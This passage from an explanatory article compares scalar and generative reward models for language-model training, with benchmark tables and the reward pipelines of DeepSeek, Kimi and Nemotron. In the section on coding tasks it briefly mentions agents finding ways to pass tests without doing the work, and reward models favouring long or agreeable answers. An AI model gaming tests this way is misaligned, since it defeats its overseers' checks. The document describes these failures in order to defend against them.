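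where u_Yes and u_No are the weights for the two words and h is the last hidden state. That is the formula for a linear reward head whose weights come from pretraining instead of a random draw. The developer no longer has to initialize a head. If the training labels are absolute judgments, the zero point also has a meaning, because it separates answers that meet the criterion from answers that don't.

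The version that uses more compute writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can work through a calculation in steps, whereas a reward head produces its score from a single pass over the text. It may judge one answer with a "Yes" or "No", from which the developer reads a score as before, or it may choose between two answers.

Choosing between two answers introduces a bias toward one position. RewardAnything-8B, a generative model that ranks answers against written criteria, showed this bias on JudgeBench, a test that mostly concerns correctness. It was right on 77.1% of pairs when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. A scalar model avoids this bias by scoring each answer separately.

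### Scalar and generative models trained on the same answers

In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues compared scalar and generative reward models trained on the same prompts and answers. Each of the dataset's 40,821 prompts had two answers, and each answer had written feedback from up to three people. The Bradley–Terry model learned from people's preferences between the answers.

For their own models, Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn the written feedback into yes-or-no judgments on particular principles, such as "clarity: yes". They kept a principle only when the other annotators had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. They then trained a 70B model to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately and a 32B model to reason before answering. The table also includes an earlier 49B generative model from Nvidia. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness,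 while PrincipleBench also covers qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, scalar head | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | Under 0.1 s |
| Immediate "Yes" or "No", given a principle | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | Under 0.1 s |
| Written reasoning, 49B | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 | Over 10 s |
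| Written reasoning, 32B, given a principle | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | Over 10 s |

The closest comparison is between the Bradley–Terry model and the 49B generative model, because neither receives a principle. The generative model scored 4.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 6.2 points higher on JudgeBench. Nearly all of the RM-Bench gain came from mathematics (82.7 to 91.4) and code (66.1 to 75.0). The two models were level on chat, and the Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead on safety. The models started from different language models, which may explain part of the gap, but written reasoning would be expected to produce this pattern if it helps mainly on questions with right or wrong answers.

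On PrincipleBench the order reverses, and every generative model did worse than every scalar one. Models that judged answers in pairs faced a stricter test because they had to choose correctly whichever answer came first. But the 32B model scored answers one at a time and still trailed the model that immediately answers "Yes" or "No" by almost 8 points, a gap too large to be chance with 487 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that generative reward models give too much weight to correctness because they usually start from models trained to reason about mathematics and code.

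Wang and colleagues, another Nvidia team, had a similar problem with scalar heads when they trained a reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* from Qwen3 14B, which can reason before it answers. The reward model scored 46.4 on RewardBench in reasoning mode and 91.7 with reasoning turned off. One trained from the older Qwen2.5 14B Instruct scored 93.2. The starting weights therefore still matter for both designs, and a model that reasons well can be a bad starting point for judging general preferences.

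The model that immediately answers "Yes" or "No" beat the Bradley–Terry model on all three benchmarks at about the same speed. However, the researchers gave it the principle that best fit each part of the test. When they used accuracy of information as the principle throughout, its lead fell from 7.4 points to 2.0 on JudgeBench and from 5.1 to 3.4 on RM-Bench. Much of the improvement on JudgeBench therefore came from giving the model a suitable principle, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot use.

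Judging with written reasoning takes at least a hundred times as long as judging without it. Scoring InstructGPT's 256,000 training answers one after another would take about 7 hours without written reasoning, at 0.1 seconds each, and about 30 days with it, at 10 seconds each. Running many judges in parallel shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a training library, reports that generative judging can also leave hardware idle while the system swaps models in and out of memory or waits for the slowest outputs.

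The extra computation did lead to a better assistant. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with GRPO, once against the 32B generative model and once against the Bradley–Terry model. On Arena Hard v2, a harder successor to ArenaHard, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the generative model and to only 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. On WildBench, another test of general assistance, it rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the generative model and fell to 67.4 with the Bradley–Terry model. The generative model also had a principle for every prompt and different training labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

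In 2026, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models from its main pipeline. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself judges answers to hard-to-verify tasks against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. This improved performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the policy could apply its own reasoning when judging new tasks.

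A policy that judges itself may also miss its own mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they started from, and here the judge and the policy are the same network. Human criticism offers one check. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains generative reward models on human-written critiques, and evaluates whether a judge's reasons agree with people's as well as whether it picks the right answer. The method improved both. Agreement on reasons matters because a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may fail on the next answer.

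### Checking answers with a program

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned reward model. It can check the final answer to a math problem against a known solution, run code against tests, or count how often a required word appears. InstructGPT's four design choices then don't apply, because there are no rankings to split and no reward model to size or initialize, and the programmer sets the zero point, for example by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

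Wang and colleagues explain in *RLBFF* that a learned reward model may give high scores to bad answers because they are long or agree with the user. A program that checks answers is more likely to reject good ones. For example, if the stored solution is "3 hours", a simple checker marks "180 minutes" wrong, and training then makes that correct answer less likely.

A program also needs tasks whose results can be checked reliably, and building such tasks has become a large part of the work. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek kept its training algorithms unchanged and attributed essentially all the gains from post-training to the scale, variety and verifiability of its synthetic tasks and environments. DeepSeek defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system.

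To make a coding task, one AI agent chooses a starting point in a real project and specifies what the tests should check. Some tests must fail before the change and pass afterward, while others must pass both times, to catch changes that break something else. A second agent builds the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector checks their attempts for errors and for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. If it finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through verification again. Because a program's score depends on the tests, weak tests can still allow overoptimization.

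Test results can also be used to train a judge model. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that reads the record of a coding agent's work and answers "YES" or "NO" to whether the agent succeeded. For 91.3% of the training data, the only label was whether the work passed its tests. The judge got a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the result and −1 otherwise. A judge trained this way can assess work that has no tests.

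This reward trains the judge to give the more likely verdict, but not to estimate a probability. Suppose 73% of a group of similar-looking attempts pass their tests. Answering "YES" gives an average reward of 0.46 and "NO" gives -0.46, so the judge does best by always answering "YES" for that group. Under the pairwise loss, by contrast, if one response is preferred 73% of the time, the best prediction is 73%.

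Learned judges are still necessary for creative writing, general helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check whether an answer is good. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the stage that used a reward model, and used programs to score answers in those subjects in later stages. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts in the reward-model stage had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. Training against the reward model still helped with mathematics and code, because it made the policy less wordy and repetitive.

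### Reward sources in open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

Technical reports from this period agree on using programs where they can. They differ on who or what judges the rest.

| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Programs | Models trained on preference pairs and safety labels | Yes, for helpfulness and safety |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Programs, including unit tests | The model's own critiques, guided by rubrics | None in the self-critique method |
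| Nemotron-Cascade, 2025 | Rules and code execution | Reward model trained on preference pairs | Yes, 72B |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Rules and tests | The policy as a generative judge, guided by rubrics | No |

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade is the closest to InstructGPT. Its reward model has a linear head, uses the Bradley–Terry loss and was trained for only one epoch because longer training gave worse results. But it started from Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and is five to nine times the size of the 8B and 14B policies it trained. A version that started from WorldPM, the model pretrained on forum answers, was ahead early in training but finished slightly behind, scoring 94.1 on RewardBench compared with 95.2.

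Nvidia took its prompts for this stage from the reward model's training data. Prompts unlike that data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores became inaccurate. A large scalar reward model therefore still needs prompts similar to its training data to score accurately.

Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, moved away from a separate scalar judge with *Kimi K2* (2025), a trillion-parameter model. Moonshot first trained the model to critique answers, using supervised learning on public and in-house preference data. *Kimi K2* then wrote several answers to a general prompt and compared them using rubrics, and these comparisons provided the reward. Training on prompts with checkable answers kept improving the critic. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to check, sentence by sentence, whether answers were faithful to their sources. Its 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi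 K3* (2026) again used reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks.

DeepSeek's change between R1 and V4 is the clearest break with the 2022 design. In V4, the judge is as large as the policy, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in the Pro version, with 49 billion active for each token.

The final V4 model was also not trained directly on reward scores. DeepSeek used GRPO to train more than ten specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the specialists' next-token probabilities on them. Rewards shaped the specialists, but the zero point and scale of those rewards could not affect this last stage.

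The open research institute Ai2 had already combined two of the alternatives, DPO and programmatic checks, in Tulu 3 in 2024.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the rewards used to train their current models, so outsiders can't tell whether these labs still train scalar reward heads, or for which tasks.
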